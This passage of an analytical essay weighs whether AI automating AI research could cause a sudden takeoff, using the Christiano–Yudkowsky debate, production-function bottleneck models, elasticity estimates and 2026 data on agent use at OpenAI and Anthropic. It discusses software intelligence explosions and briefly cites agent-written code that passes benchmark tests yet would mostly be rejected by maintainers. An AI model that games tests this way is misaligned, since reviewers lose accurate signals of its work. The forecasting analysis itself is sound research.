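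That prediction has held up well. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, after years of writing a smaller share less reliably. The acceleration of 2026 therefore counts against the claim that a nearly complete AI researcher is almost worthless. The claim could still be true, because METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and the missing part could be research judgement. But then it is hard to see what would refute it, since however much models help, someone can always name another part they lack.

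Christiano allowed for one kind of sudden takeoff. He thought it very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research, or were unable to, for reasons unrelated to its ability, and then one day became willing. This would be a clear example of a catch-up jump. Laboratories have so far been eager to use AI this way, but his scenario could still apply to any decisions they reserve for people as a precaution.

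In their published discussion with Cotra, Christiano and Yudkowsky also looked for events that would show which of them was right. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that a machine would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, before the world economy was growing by a sustained 7% a year. Yudkowsky put the chance of a proof before the end of the world at about 40% if the end came within roughly five years, and 65% if it took longer. A proof found with AI arrived in November 2026, before any such growth.

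Yudkowsky expected the world to end before growth rose much, so the two estimates concern nearly the same event. Dividing his estimate by Christiano's gives a ratio of between 1.2 and 2, so the proof is weak evidence in Yudkowsky's favour. It mainly supports his view that AI can become extremely capable before the economy changes much. We learn little from it about whether AI's help with research will arrive suddenly.

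### Where to draw the field

Yudkowsky observed that new technologies often begin as odd prototypes inside large fields, because most of the money has gone elsewhere. Many people were spending money on other ways to travel when the Wright brothers flew. Companies were investing billions in better software when AlphaGo appeared, but no other medium-sized team with a large company's chips was trying to build anything similar.

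Readers of the debate objected more generally that Christiano's prediction depends on what counts as the field. In 1903, few people were working on heavier-than-air flight, but flight in general, including balloons and airships, was fairly crowded. If a small group finds a technique that transforms AI research, a defender of Christiano can say afterwards that AI was crowded but the technique was not. The theory would then fit any outcome, so it could not be used to predict whether a jump will happen.

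The retesting argument has the same weakness. A laboratory may try its latest models on research every six weeks, but if nobody has seriously tried some other technique since 2022, the hidden gain from that technique has been building up ever since.

Christiano doubted that an important technique could stay neglected for long. He thought anything that helped with general problem-solving would also help with the other things people do with AI, since "it's all the same stuff". He was also betting that a new approach would first appear when it was slightly worse than the established one. People in a small field may ignore it until it is better, but those in a large field usually invest in it while it is still behind, so observers can follow both approaches and estimate when the new one will overtake the old.

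How much warning this gives depends on how fast each approach improves. Suppose the established technique is $B$ times as good as the newcomer at first, and that the two improve by $g$ and $n$ doublings a year. The newcomer then catches up after

$$T = \frac{\log_2 B}{n - g}$$

years. The figures below are invented and give the established technique a tenfold lead.

| The newcomer doubles every | Time to catch up if the established technique doubles yearly | Time to catch up if it doubles every six months |
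|---|---|---|
| Six months | 3.3 years | never |
| Three months | 13 months | 20 months |
| Month | 3.6 months | 4.0 months |

When the newcomer catches up, the two are equally good, so the best available AI starts improving at the newcomer's faster rate but does not jump. Outsiders would still see a jump if the developers kept their technique secret until it was well ahead.

This reply does not settle how to define a field, but Christiano also proposed a test that largely avoids the problem by comparing the work behind a new idea with all the earlier work on the same task. Yudkowsky asked him about a case in which a hundred startups have $10 billion between them, and one spends $100 million and finds a way to use a tenth of the computing power. Christiano counted only the $100 million, so he would call this a large gain from a small effort, the kind of event he expects to become rare.

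Christiano also said he would be very surprised if, within a few years of 2021, one clever innovation were worth as much as four times the computing power. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, had exceeded that in 2017. By his reading of the original paper, it was worth about ten times the computing power for translating English into French and a hundred times for English into German. He accepted this as evidence against his view, but expected such gains to shrink as AI grew. He said it would be very far from what he expected if teams of ten or twenty people were still finding hundredfold gains as AI neared the point of transforming the world.

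If the objection is right, the decisive advance in automating AI research could come from a small group working on something that the large laboratories ignore. The acceleration of 2026 came instead from language models, the most crowded part of AI, and Anthropic is one of the companies that have invested most in them. This supports Christiano, but the success of language models also gives researchers less reason to try anything else, which allows a hidden gain to build up.

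### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thinks language models lack the ability to keep learning as they work. Patel (2025) argues that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and improve with practice. A language model can adapt to a user during a session, but then loses most of what it has learned. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes on what went wrong. By June 2025 he had probably spent over a hundred hours building small tools with language models for his podcast, and he rated their work on simple writing and editing tasks at five out of ten.

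He expected "a huge discontinuity in the value of the models" once developers solved continual learning. Copies of a model could do many different jobs and combine what each had learned, which no group of people can do. He thought such a model might quickly become superintelligent in practice, even without further algorithmic improvements.

In a comment on Patel's essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that a human brain performs about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations in a lifetime. He expected AI companies soon to use $10^{27}$ to train one model, or about 3,300 lifetimes' worth. On these figures, if a model could learn as much from each experience as the best human learners, using about as much computing power as a brain, existing computers would be enough to make it vastly superhuman almost at once.

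Greenblatt reached a different conclusion than Patel did. He saw the gap between human and machine learning as a matter of degree. In his view, models learn less from each attempt than people do and are worse at judging whether they did well, but both abilities were already improving. He expected AI companies to compensate with more data and computing power, and to automate AI research fully before their models could learn as efficiently as the best people.

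Patel himself did not expect the ability to arrive all at once. Companies have strong reasons to release new features early, so he expected a broken early version and plenty of warning. In June he gave even odds that AI would learn any white-collar job as well as a person by 2032. By December, in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he was surer that progress would be gradual. He compared it to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, which GPT-3 made famous in 2020 and which has been improving since. He expected laboratories to release something they called continual learning in 2026, but thought reaching human level might take another five to ten years. He also expected rivals to soon imitate whoever came first, and thought the millionth copy of a model at work would probably learn little that the others had not.

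So the writer who made the missing-ingredient argument now expects the ingredient to arrive in stages. His December essay does give another reason why the value of AI models could rise suddenly, which is that people differ enormously in how much they contribute. The best AI researchers are worth billions of dollars to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, while many people would add nothing to such work. Copies of a model, by contrast, are about equally capable. Comparing models with the median person therefore overstates what they can add, but their impact could be "quite explosive" once they match the best people.

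A model that learned on the job would presumably be a much better researcher, because it could remember which experiments had failed and share those lessons with every copy of itself. But Patel and his critics disagree about whether this ability will come before or after automated research. One common plan is to build an automated researcher first and let millions of copies work out how to learn from experience. Patel found it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century.

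A co-writer of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, took the opposite view in a comment on Patel's first essay. He expected superhuman coding to come first and to speed up the search for better algorithms, so an advance one might intuitively expect in 2032 could then arrive within months.

The events of 2026 favour Patel's critics on this question. AI has sped up research at one of the leading laboratories, and METR's explanation does not rely on a breakthrough in learning on the job, so models can evidently help research a great deal without one. But METR measured the speed-up on well-specified tasks, and discovering a new way to learn is not one of those. The speed-up also does not show how much more useful the same models would be if they could learn as people do.

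### A successor to language models

Continual learning could be added to language models, but a different kind of system could also replace them. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on brain-like AI, argues in *Foom & Doom* (2025) that a different method will overtake language models quickly. Yudkowsky held a related view in 2021. He did not think that making existing networks larger would lead to artificial general intelligence, and expected it to take one to four more big insights. He thought the last insight of that size was the discovery of how to train networks with many layers, and did not count the transformer as one.

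Such a method might attract little notice until late. Language models begin by imitating an enormous amount of human writing, so even early ones could do something people wanted. A system that had to learn mainly from its own experience would have no such head start and could look useless for most of its development. By the time it was good enough to interest an AI company, it might already be improving very fast.

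Two other participants in the debate gave reasons to doubt this. Carl Shulman, a researcher who shares many of Christiano's views, argued that a single good idea does not usually change everything, in computer science or elsewhere. He fully expected AI to speed up its own development, but said that an unprecedented leap in algorithms at the same moment would be a "separate, additional miracle". Ajeya Cotra explained that, in Christiano's view, the relevant kind of AI has already had its equivalent of the Wright brothers' first flight, and it had as little immediate effect as theirs did.

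Shulman's objection is strongest if the discovery of a new method is independent of the acceleration in research, and it may not be. When AI speeds up research, people can test more ideas in a year, including unusual ones that no laboratory would have given its staff time to pursue. The faster progress of 2026 therefore makes a rare discovery, such as a new method, more likely, even though that progress came from the models the new method would replace.

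If someone did find one, AI laboratories could start using it for research almost at once. Patel quotes Byrnes's reply to people who expect businesses to adopt advanced AI slowly. Byrnes says that skilled, enterprising immigrants fit into an economy immediately, and that AI with the same abilities would too. A laboratory would need even less preparation, since it already has computers, experiments and a staff used to working with AI.

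The acceleration also makes language models harder to overtake, but how much harder depends on how fast the challenger improves. In the invented figures above, a challenger that doubles every six months catches up in about three years if the established technique doubles yearly, but never does if the established technique also doubles every six months. A challenger that doubles every month catches up in both cases, only about eleven days later in the second. Rapid progress in language models is therefore good evidence against a successor that improves only slightly faster, but hardly any evidence against the kind Byrnes expects.

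## The case that bottlenecks would absorb a jump

Even if one of these routes made models several times as useful to researchers within a few months, the pace of AI progress might change little, because research needs more than labour. Experiments use scarce computing power, and a large one can run for weeks however quickly its designers think. People also have to choose the questions and decide which results to trust. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, accepts that AI tools are "abruptly transforming" engineering and research jobs, and he expects a year or more of rapid progress. But he does not think this will lead to a fast takeoff.

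### Slow institutions and open-ended work

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the transformation of society more than AI's abilities will. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. The researchers do not regard such limits as permanent, and they want to find out whether drug testing could become faster. Narayanan and Kapoor made an earlier version of this case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

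Most of this argument is about what happens once a technology leaves the laboratory. It gives good reason to doubt that a jump in AI research would quickly transform hospitals or courts, but less reason to doubt that it would speed up AI research itself, which a few companies carry out on their own computers.

Another point from Kapoor and colleagues does apply inside the laboratories. Most tests of AI's research ability use well-specified tasks, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on these and on open-ended work. In their own first trials, leading agents did open-ended AI research and wrote papers that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. The agents were older than the best models of late 2026, and the team plans to repeat the trials as models improve. Peer review is also a strict test of usefulness, since an agent that cannot produce publishable research alone may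 still save a researcher most of the work. But if people must keep doing the open-ended part, that part could delay the rest of the research.

### Labour and computing power

Economists who study AI research put more weight on computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for R&D in 2024 went to the final training of its models, while the other 90% went to experiments. Automated researchers also need chips, so unless a company buys more, running them leaves fewer chips for experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to running its own coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

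How much this matters depends on whether extra labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. Economists describe the trade-off with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. Let $L$ be research labour, from people and AI together, and $K$ the computing power available for experiments. Set both to 1 at today's level. Research output, also 1 today, is then

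$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\rho} + (1-\gamma) L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

The weight $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reflects how much computing power matters relative to labour at today's mix of the two. The dispute is over $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of computing power, a company that minimises its costs will use about $\sigma$% more computing power per researcher. An elasticity of zero means the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis. The inputs are complements if the elasticity is below 1, so a shortage of one limits what the other can do, and substitutes if it is above 1.

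Take equal weights ($\gamma = 0.5$), hold computing power at 1 and let labour rise tenfold. At an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula becomes $\sqrt{K \times L}$, a form known as Cobb–Douglas, and output rises to $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. At an elasticity of 0.5, $\rho$ equals −1 and output is

$$F = \frac{1}{0.5/1 + 0.5/10} = \frac{1}{0.55} \approx 1.8$$

More labour shrinks only the second term in the denominator. Even with unlimited labour, the first term stays at 0.5, so output can never exceed $1/0.5 = 2$. It is as if researchers spent half their time waiting for experiments, and better assistants could shorten only the other half.

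| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | none |

If labour uplift jumps from 2 to 10, research output rises from 1.33 to 1.82 at an elasticity of 0.5, a gain of 36%. At an elasticity of 1, output more than doubles. Bottlenecks could therefore absorb most of a jump in usefulness, but only if the elasticity is well below 1.

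The ceiling also depends on the weights, which the table assumes are equal. At an elasticity of 0.5 the ceiling is $1/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the weight on computing power, so cutting that weight from 0.5 to 0.2 raises the ceiling from 2 to 5. A laboratory with plenty of chips and too few good researchers would gain much more from extra labour than the table suggests.

Similar arithmetic applies to tasks that only people can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) shows that if AI can do a share $\alpha$ of research tasks, unlimited AI labour can raise research capacity by at most a factor of

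$$\frac{1}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

where $\sigma$ now measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. At an elasticity of 0.5, the limit is fourfold if AI can do half the tasks and a hundredfold if it can do nine-tenths. The fourfold limit is higher than the ceiling of 2 in the table because people whose tasks AI takes over can move to the tasks that remain. So the chasm that Kapoor and colleagues describe would hold research back severely only if open-ended tasks make up a large part of it.

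### From research output to pace

More research output does not raise the pace of progress in proportion. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu describe the improvement of AI methods as

$$\dot{A} = \theta A^{\phi} F^{\lambda}$$

Here $A$ is the quality of the methods, $\dot{A}$ is how fast it grows, and $\theta$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ is at most 1, and a value below 1 accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If $\phi$ is below 1, each further proportional improvement is harder to find than the last, so a one-time rise in research output speeds up progress, but the effect fades.

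The effect of a jump would not fade if better methods made AI researchers more productive quickly enough to compensate. Whitfill and Wu find that this could happen without extra hardware if the elasticity and $\phi + \lambda$ both exceed 1. If the elasticity is below 1, the ceiling on research output stops the loop unless $\phi$ itself exceeds 1. They consider such a high $\phi$ fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion of progress.

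Cunningham and colleagues describe another way an acceleration could run out. AI will probably help with some parts of model training more than others. If two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper, the total cost falls to 55% of what it was, a 1.8-fold improvement. Even making that process free would only halve the total cost. Some processes also have little room to improve. If the programs that run on the chips already use 50% of their capacity, they can at most double in efficiency. The economists call the result a growth spurt, in which progress speeds up while AI improves the parts it is good at, then stalls when the remaining parts dominate.

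Cunningham and colleagues also estimated that an acceleration would sustain itself only if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, and Anthropic's engineers have reported a fourfold uplift from using Claude. That is about 9% a point, which is below the threshold, and they think the engineers' figure is very likely too high.

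But 9% is an average, which would be misleading if usefulness jumped, and they think the return is rising. If the uplift had doubled over the first twelve points and doubled again over the last four, the return over those last four points would be 19% a point.

### Why the estimates of the elasticity conflict

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity for AI research itself. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The more readily a company can replace people with chips, the further it should have shifted towards chips. Their 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would make the two inputs strong substitutes.

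Whitfill and Wu then allowed for the possibility that small experiments are a poor guide to large models, and that research depends on near-frontier experiments. These are close in size to a company's largest training runs and use more computing power every year. They divided each company's research computing power by the amount it used for training to get the number of such experiments it could run. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

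Companies devoted a growing share of their research budgets to chips, which could mean either that computing power can readily replace labour or that it can't, depending on what the companies wanted to buy. If they wanted raw computing power, they bought far more of it as its price fell, as people do with a good substitute. If they wanted near-frontier experiments, they kept paying even as the price rose faster than wages, which suggests that labour could not replace experiments.

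Better data might have decided between the two, but companies do not publish what they spend on experiments. Whitfill and Wu therefore assumed, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, that research used a third as much computing power as training for every company in every year. This holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the estimate of −0.10 depends entirely on how staff numbers changed. The staff numbers include employees who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and similar sources. The one-third figure also looks very different from Epoch AI's estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's R&D computing power that year, although the two may define training differently. An error in the ratio would be harmless if the true ratio had stayed constant, but the −0.10 could be badly wrong if it changed a lot.

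Whitfill and Wu also helped write *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls their findings inconclusive. It suggests that laboratories give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare the results. A cheaper method is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

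### The reply from Forethought

Without a reliable figure for AI research, sceptics have borrowed estimates from other industries. Epoch AI's researchers pointed to an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If AI research were similar, they argued, an acceleration driven by better methods without more hardware would "fizzle out" before efficiency had improved tenfold. Tom Davidson responds to this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), where he calculates that an elasticity of 0.7 implies a ceiling of about six times today's pace (five without his rounding). Published estimates for other parts of the economy imply ceilings between about 2 and 100 times today's pace.

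Davidson gives several reasons to expect a higher elasticity in AI research. The estimates come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas automated research could multiply labour by thousands. They also measure the effect of having more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Estimates tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise to use whatever they have in abundance. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise in days or weeks, though they would probably need experiments to find out which arrangement works.

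He also argues that computing power is the wrong input to hold fixed. Research needs experiments, and when methods become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many at a given level of ability. In Whitfill and Wu's near-frontier model, however, better methods leave the number of full-size experiments unchanged if companies use the savings to train more capable models. Davidson answers that methods kept improving over the past decade even though the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips, which meant the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments. This is strong evidence against an elasticity near zero, but weaker evidence against 0.5 or 0.7, because the companies were also hiring rapidly and the extra staff could have made up for some of the missing experiments.

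Davidson also argues that the ceilings are too low. He finds it implausible that unlimited superintelligent labour could not make progress even ten times faster, since it could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every step. The ceiling is usually derived from an estimate of the elasticity, but Davidson starts with a judgement about the ceiling. That judgement comes from his own analysis and conversations with AI researchers, not from a measurement. He also points out that progress needs only one workable route, and some routes, such as improving the software around a model, may not need large experiments.

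Davidson concludes that the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1. With equal weights, a tenfold rise in labour multiplies output by 2.8 at 0.83 and by 3.2 at 1, so the choice within that range hardly matters. He thinks it makes little difference until labour has grown about a hundred-thousandfold, but that threshold seems too high, because a thousandfold rise already multiplies output by 10 at 0.83 and by 32 at 1.

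In a software intelligence explosion, progress keeps accelerating because AI improves its own methods on existing hardware. Forethought's Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, think one would probably (about 60%) compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. They give about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years, which would put AI at least nine years ahead of its old trend, about as far as the jump in Go. But they assume that AI has completely taken over AI research, which would multiply labour far more than tenfold.

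### Running the model backwards

The same model can also be used in reverse, to estimate the labour uplift behind a change in pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the doubled pace of progress in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the doubling, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

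If training compute grew no faster than before, better methods must account for the whole change. Their combined effect, effective compute, is the compute multipliers from better methods times the computing power used for training. Scores on a capabilities index rise roughly in line with the logarithm of effective compute, so the two growth rates add. Let $m$ be the old growth rate of the compute multipliers, $m'$ the new one, and $t$ the unchanged growth rate of training compute. Doubling the total gives

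$$m' + t = 2(m + t), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{m'}{m} = 2 + \frac{t}{m}$$

If methods and training compute used to contribute equally, multipliers must now be growing three times as fast. If methods contributed two-thirds, multipliers must be growing 2.5 times as fast. These two cases are the ends of Cotra's range. Cunningham and colleagues collected growth rates that give a somewhat higher range. They put training compute growth at four to five times a year, and the estimates they list for methods run from 2.5 to ten times a year, apart from one of 1.5 for small models. With training compute growing 4.5-fold a year, multipliers must be growing 2.7 times as fast if methods improve tenfold a year, and 3.6 times as fast if methods improve 2.5-fold.

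Cotra widens her range to between two and three, because both the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. She then assumes a Cobb–Douglas function with equal weights. If the computing power for experiments stays on its old path, research output rises with the square root of labour, so labour must rise by the square of the speed-up, or between four and nine times. Other elasticities give very different answers:

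| Elasticity | Labour uplift needed if multipliers grow twice as fast | Labour uplift needed if they grow three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | more than any finite amount | impossible |
| 0.7 | 5.4 | 26 |
| 0.83 | 4.5 | 12 |
| 1 | 4 | 9 |
| 2.58 | 3.2 | 5.8 |

The top row is a problem for the sceptics. If labour alone tripled the growth of compute multipliers, an elasticity of 0.5 with equal weights cannot be right, because it allows at most a doubling. To keep an elasticity that low, a sceptic would have to put much less weight on computing power, dispute the measured acceleration, or find another cause for it.

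Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, proposes growth in computing power for experiments as another cause. This is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out, and a company has good reason to provide more of it when AI makes researchers more productive. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in methods is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times R&D computing power to the power 0.45. If both inputs grow by the same factor, progress does too, so a speed-up of two to three would need a labour uplift of only two to three, instead of four to nine. The same would be true at any elasticity in this model, so an elasticity of 0.5 would again be possible. Tadepalli calculates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, compared with METR's estimate of 80%.

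Cotra's result therefore depends mainly on two assumptions: that computing power for experiments did not grow faster than before, and that labour can substitute for it as easily as a Cobb–Douglas function allows. The result also depends on the size of the measured acceleration. If progress had become 1.5 times as fast instead of twice as fast, and methods and training compute had contributed equally to progress beforehand, multipliers would be growing twice as fast and the labour uplift would be four instead of nine.

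She also raises her estimate because faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so holding the new pace takes more and more labour. The number of human researchers still grows at about its old rate, so AI has to supply the difference. She suggests that after several months of faster progress the uplift may need to be about tenfold, although she calls this very uncertain. A tenfold uplift here means that every researcher could think, read and type ten times as fast, which is worth more than having ten times as many staff.

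On these figures, a tenfold uplift in labour has only doubled the pace, so bottlenecks have already absorbed most of a large rise in usefulness. But the calculation is not evidence of this absorption, because it assumes the bottlenecks to derive the tenfold figure. Evidence would require a separate measurement of the uplift. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about twelvefold, which fits well, but people's estimates of their own productivity are unreliable.

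METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a more direct method. In a pilot experiment, METR randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of working time to make a training script run faster. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour results after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment did not compare either model with unaided work, so it does not give the total uplift. Fable 5 would provide a tenfold uplift on this task only if Opus 4.6 already provided an uplift of about 5.5 times.

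## Whether AI research lags behind other uses of AI

A catch-up jump can happen only in an area that lags behind, and some parts of AI research may lag even if others do not. The work ranges from fixing a crashed program to deciding which idea deserves a month of computing power, and models are far better at some of these tasks than at others.

### How much attention AI research gets

In autumn 2025 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set out the company's target dates, predicting AI that could do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028. The Information, a technology news site, described automated research as one reason OpenAI had concentrated so heavily on coding. Some of the company's work on coding was therefore also work towards automating AI research.

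OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that it had met the first goal. It used "intern" to mean a system that can finish well-specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher days. People still choose the tasks, so OpenAI could meet this goal without improving its models' research judgement.

OpenAI's researchers do most of this through agents, models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps. Until June 2026, the research organisation's agents together ran for less time than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) puts the October figure at 5.7 per researcher. At list prices, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in August and $2,400 in October. The cost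 grew faster than the running time, and OpenAI notes that a switch to more expensive models may be part of the reason.

OpenAI also compared its own departments and found that the median researcher produced 56 times as much text and code with AI in June 2026 as in November 2025. The increase was 32-fold in customer support, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in the legal department. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, gives similar figures for researchers and lawyers. These increases reveal little about how much each department used AI at the start, and the median researcher was still using coding agents only modestly in January. So the use of agents in research went from marginal to major within a year at OpenAI, which had wanted this all along.

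Companies could also decide to focus less on using AI in research. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki called for a voluntary slowdown at about the time the September report came out. If companies held back and later changed their minds, they would create the one kind of jump that Christiano thought very likely.

### The parts of AI research

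For its September report, OpenAI sorted its agents' output with a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into six parts. On the evidence of 2026, agents rank roughly as follows, from leading to lagging:

| Part | What it includes | How well agents do it |
|---|---|---|
| Build | Code and datasets | Leading, with weak spots in specialised code |
| Run | Training runs, tests, hardware, serving models to users | Leading, especially at watching runs for problems |
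| Analyse | Experiments, models, outside work | Good at finding faults, uneven at reading noisy results |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Probably in the middle, though few people have measured it |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Good at adapting known methods, seldom original |
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Lagging |

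In January most of the agents' output was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and the monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. That share would be small even if agents planned well, because stating a decision takes far less text than writing a program. OpenAI gives better evidence when it says that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

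There are small signs that OpenAI researchers ask each other for less technical help than they used to. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts also declined in one of the main channels where researchers ask other teams for help, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those requests went instead.

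### What OpenAI's agents finish unaided

On 18 November OpenAI published a second report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often agents complete a task without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures. The last column is the change in the odds.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 | Rise in the odds |
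|---|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% | 2.9 times |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% | 3.6 times |

For its September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to read work sessions, estimate how long a person would have taken, and judge whether the agent in each session had succeeded. It left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. The November comparison used an updated version of this method. An AI therefore did much of the grading, and the time bands are estimates.

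Between May and November, AI's odds of success on ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games rose almost 900-fold. Over a similar period, its odds on OpenAI's research tasks rose about threefold. The two figures are not fully comparable, because ARC-AGI-3 is a fixed test, while researchers choose each day which tasks to give an agent.

Their choices can change the average even if the agents stay the same. From 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, and at 25% of tasks that involved writing code to serve models to users. Suppose researchers delegated only these two kinds of work, with a share $m$ going to monitoring. The overall success rate would be

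$$S = 0.25 + 0.54m$$

If $m$ rose from 10% to 50%, the overall rate would rise from 30% to 52%, nearly as big a gain as the one OpenAI measured for two-to-four-hour tasks, even if no agent had improved. The bias can also hide some of the agents' improvement, because researchers trust better agents with harder work, which lowers the success rate. OpenAI found that its researchers delegated longer and more high-level tasks over the year. Grouping tasks by length corrects for part of this, but two three-hour jobs can differ greatly in how hard they are for an agent. OpenAI could separate improvements in its agents from changes in the mix of tasks by giving its March and October agents the same set of tasks.

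The estimates also leave out tasks that researchers never delegated, which presumably include much of what agents do worst. On the other hand, an agent that can't finish a task alone may still save time. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September data needed at least one human intervention. But automatic tests can overstate an agent's success. METR's *Notes* summarise a March 2026 finding that the people who maintain software projects would reject about half of the agent-written code that passes the tests in a well-known programming benchmark.

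The 25% for serving code means that AI is weak at some tasks even within engineering. Such code has to run fast on a company's own machines, and public examples probably teach a model little about those machines. But a computer can check whether the code works and how fast it runs, so a company could train its agents on such tasks as soon as it decided to. If a small catch-up jump happened in any part of engineering, serving code would be a likely place for it.

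In *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong looked at the charts in the November report and found that the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off even though lines of code per contributor had risen about eightfold. Computing power may be limiting the number of experiments, which would fit the bottleneck argument. People may also be able to think of, or keep track of, only so many experiments worth running.

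OpenAI's researchers seem to value agents less than their bills suggest. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep frontier agents for three months. If a team with agents and 60% of its staff does as well as the full team without them, agents multiply its labour by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. The choice was hypothetical, but 1.7 is far below the tenfold uplift that Cotra suggested for Anthropic.

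Interviews at OpenAI suggested that judgement was the agents' main weakness in research. The Rundown AI reports that researchers criticised this judgement and complained of "AI slop". Among the ideas OpenAI sampled, researchers credited people with those behind GPT-6 Astra, the September model. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said that the company's agent Codex had helped to produce key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their lead in ideas. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and "helped" may mean anything from one useful suggestion to most of the thinking. Still, these accounts suggest that agents were catching up in research design even as researchers complained about their judgement.

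### The NanoGPT speedrun

Public contests show more clearly who contributed which ideas. The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?* is about METR's RE-Bench, an early test of agents on research engineering from November 2024. The NanoGPT speedrun, which also began in 2024, has a longer record of human work to compare agents with. Contestants train a small language model to a fixed accuracy on eight GPUs as fast as they can. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 people and teams set 77 records, and the training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

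In April 2026, METR (2026) classified every record by where its main idea came from. Successive speed-ups multiply, so the last column compares their logarithms.

| Origin of the idea | Combined speed-up | Approximate share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Imported directly from a paper or software library | 6.7 times | 55% |
| Adapted from earlier work | 3.0 times | 32% |
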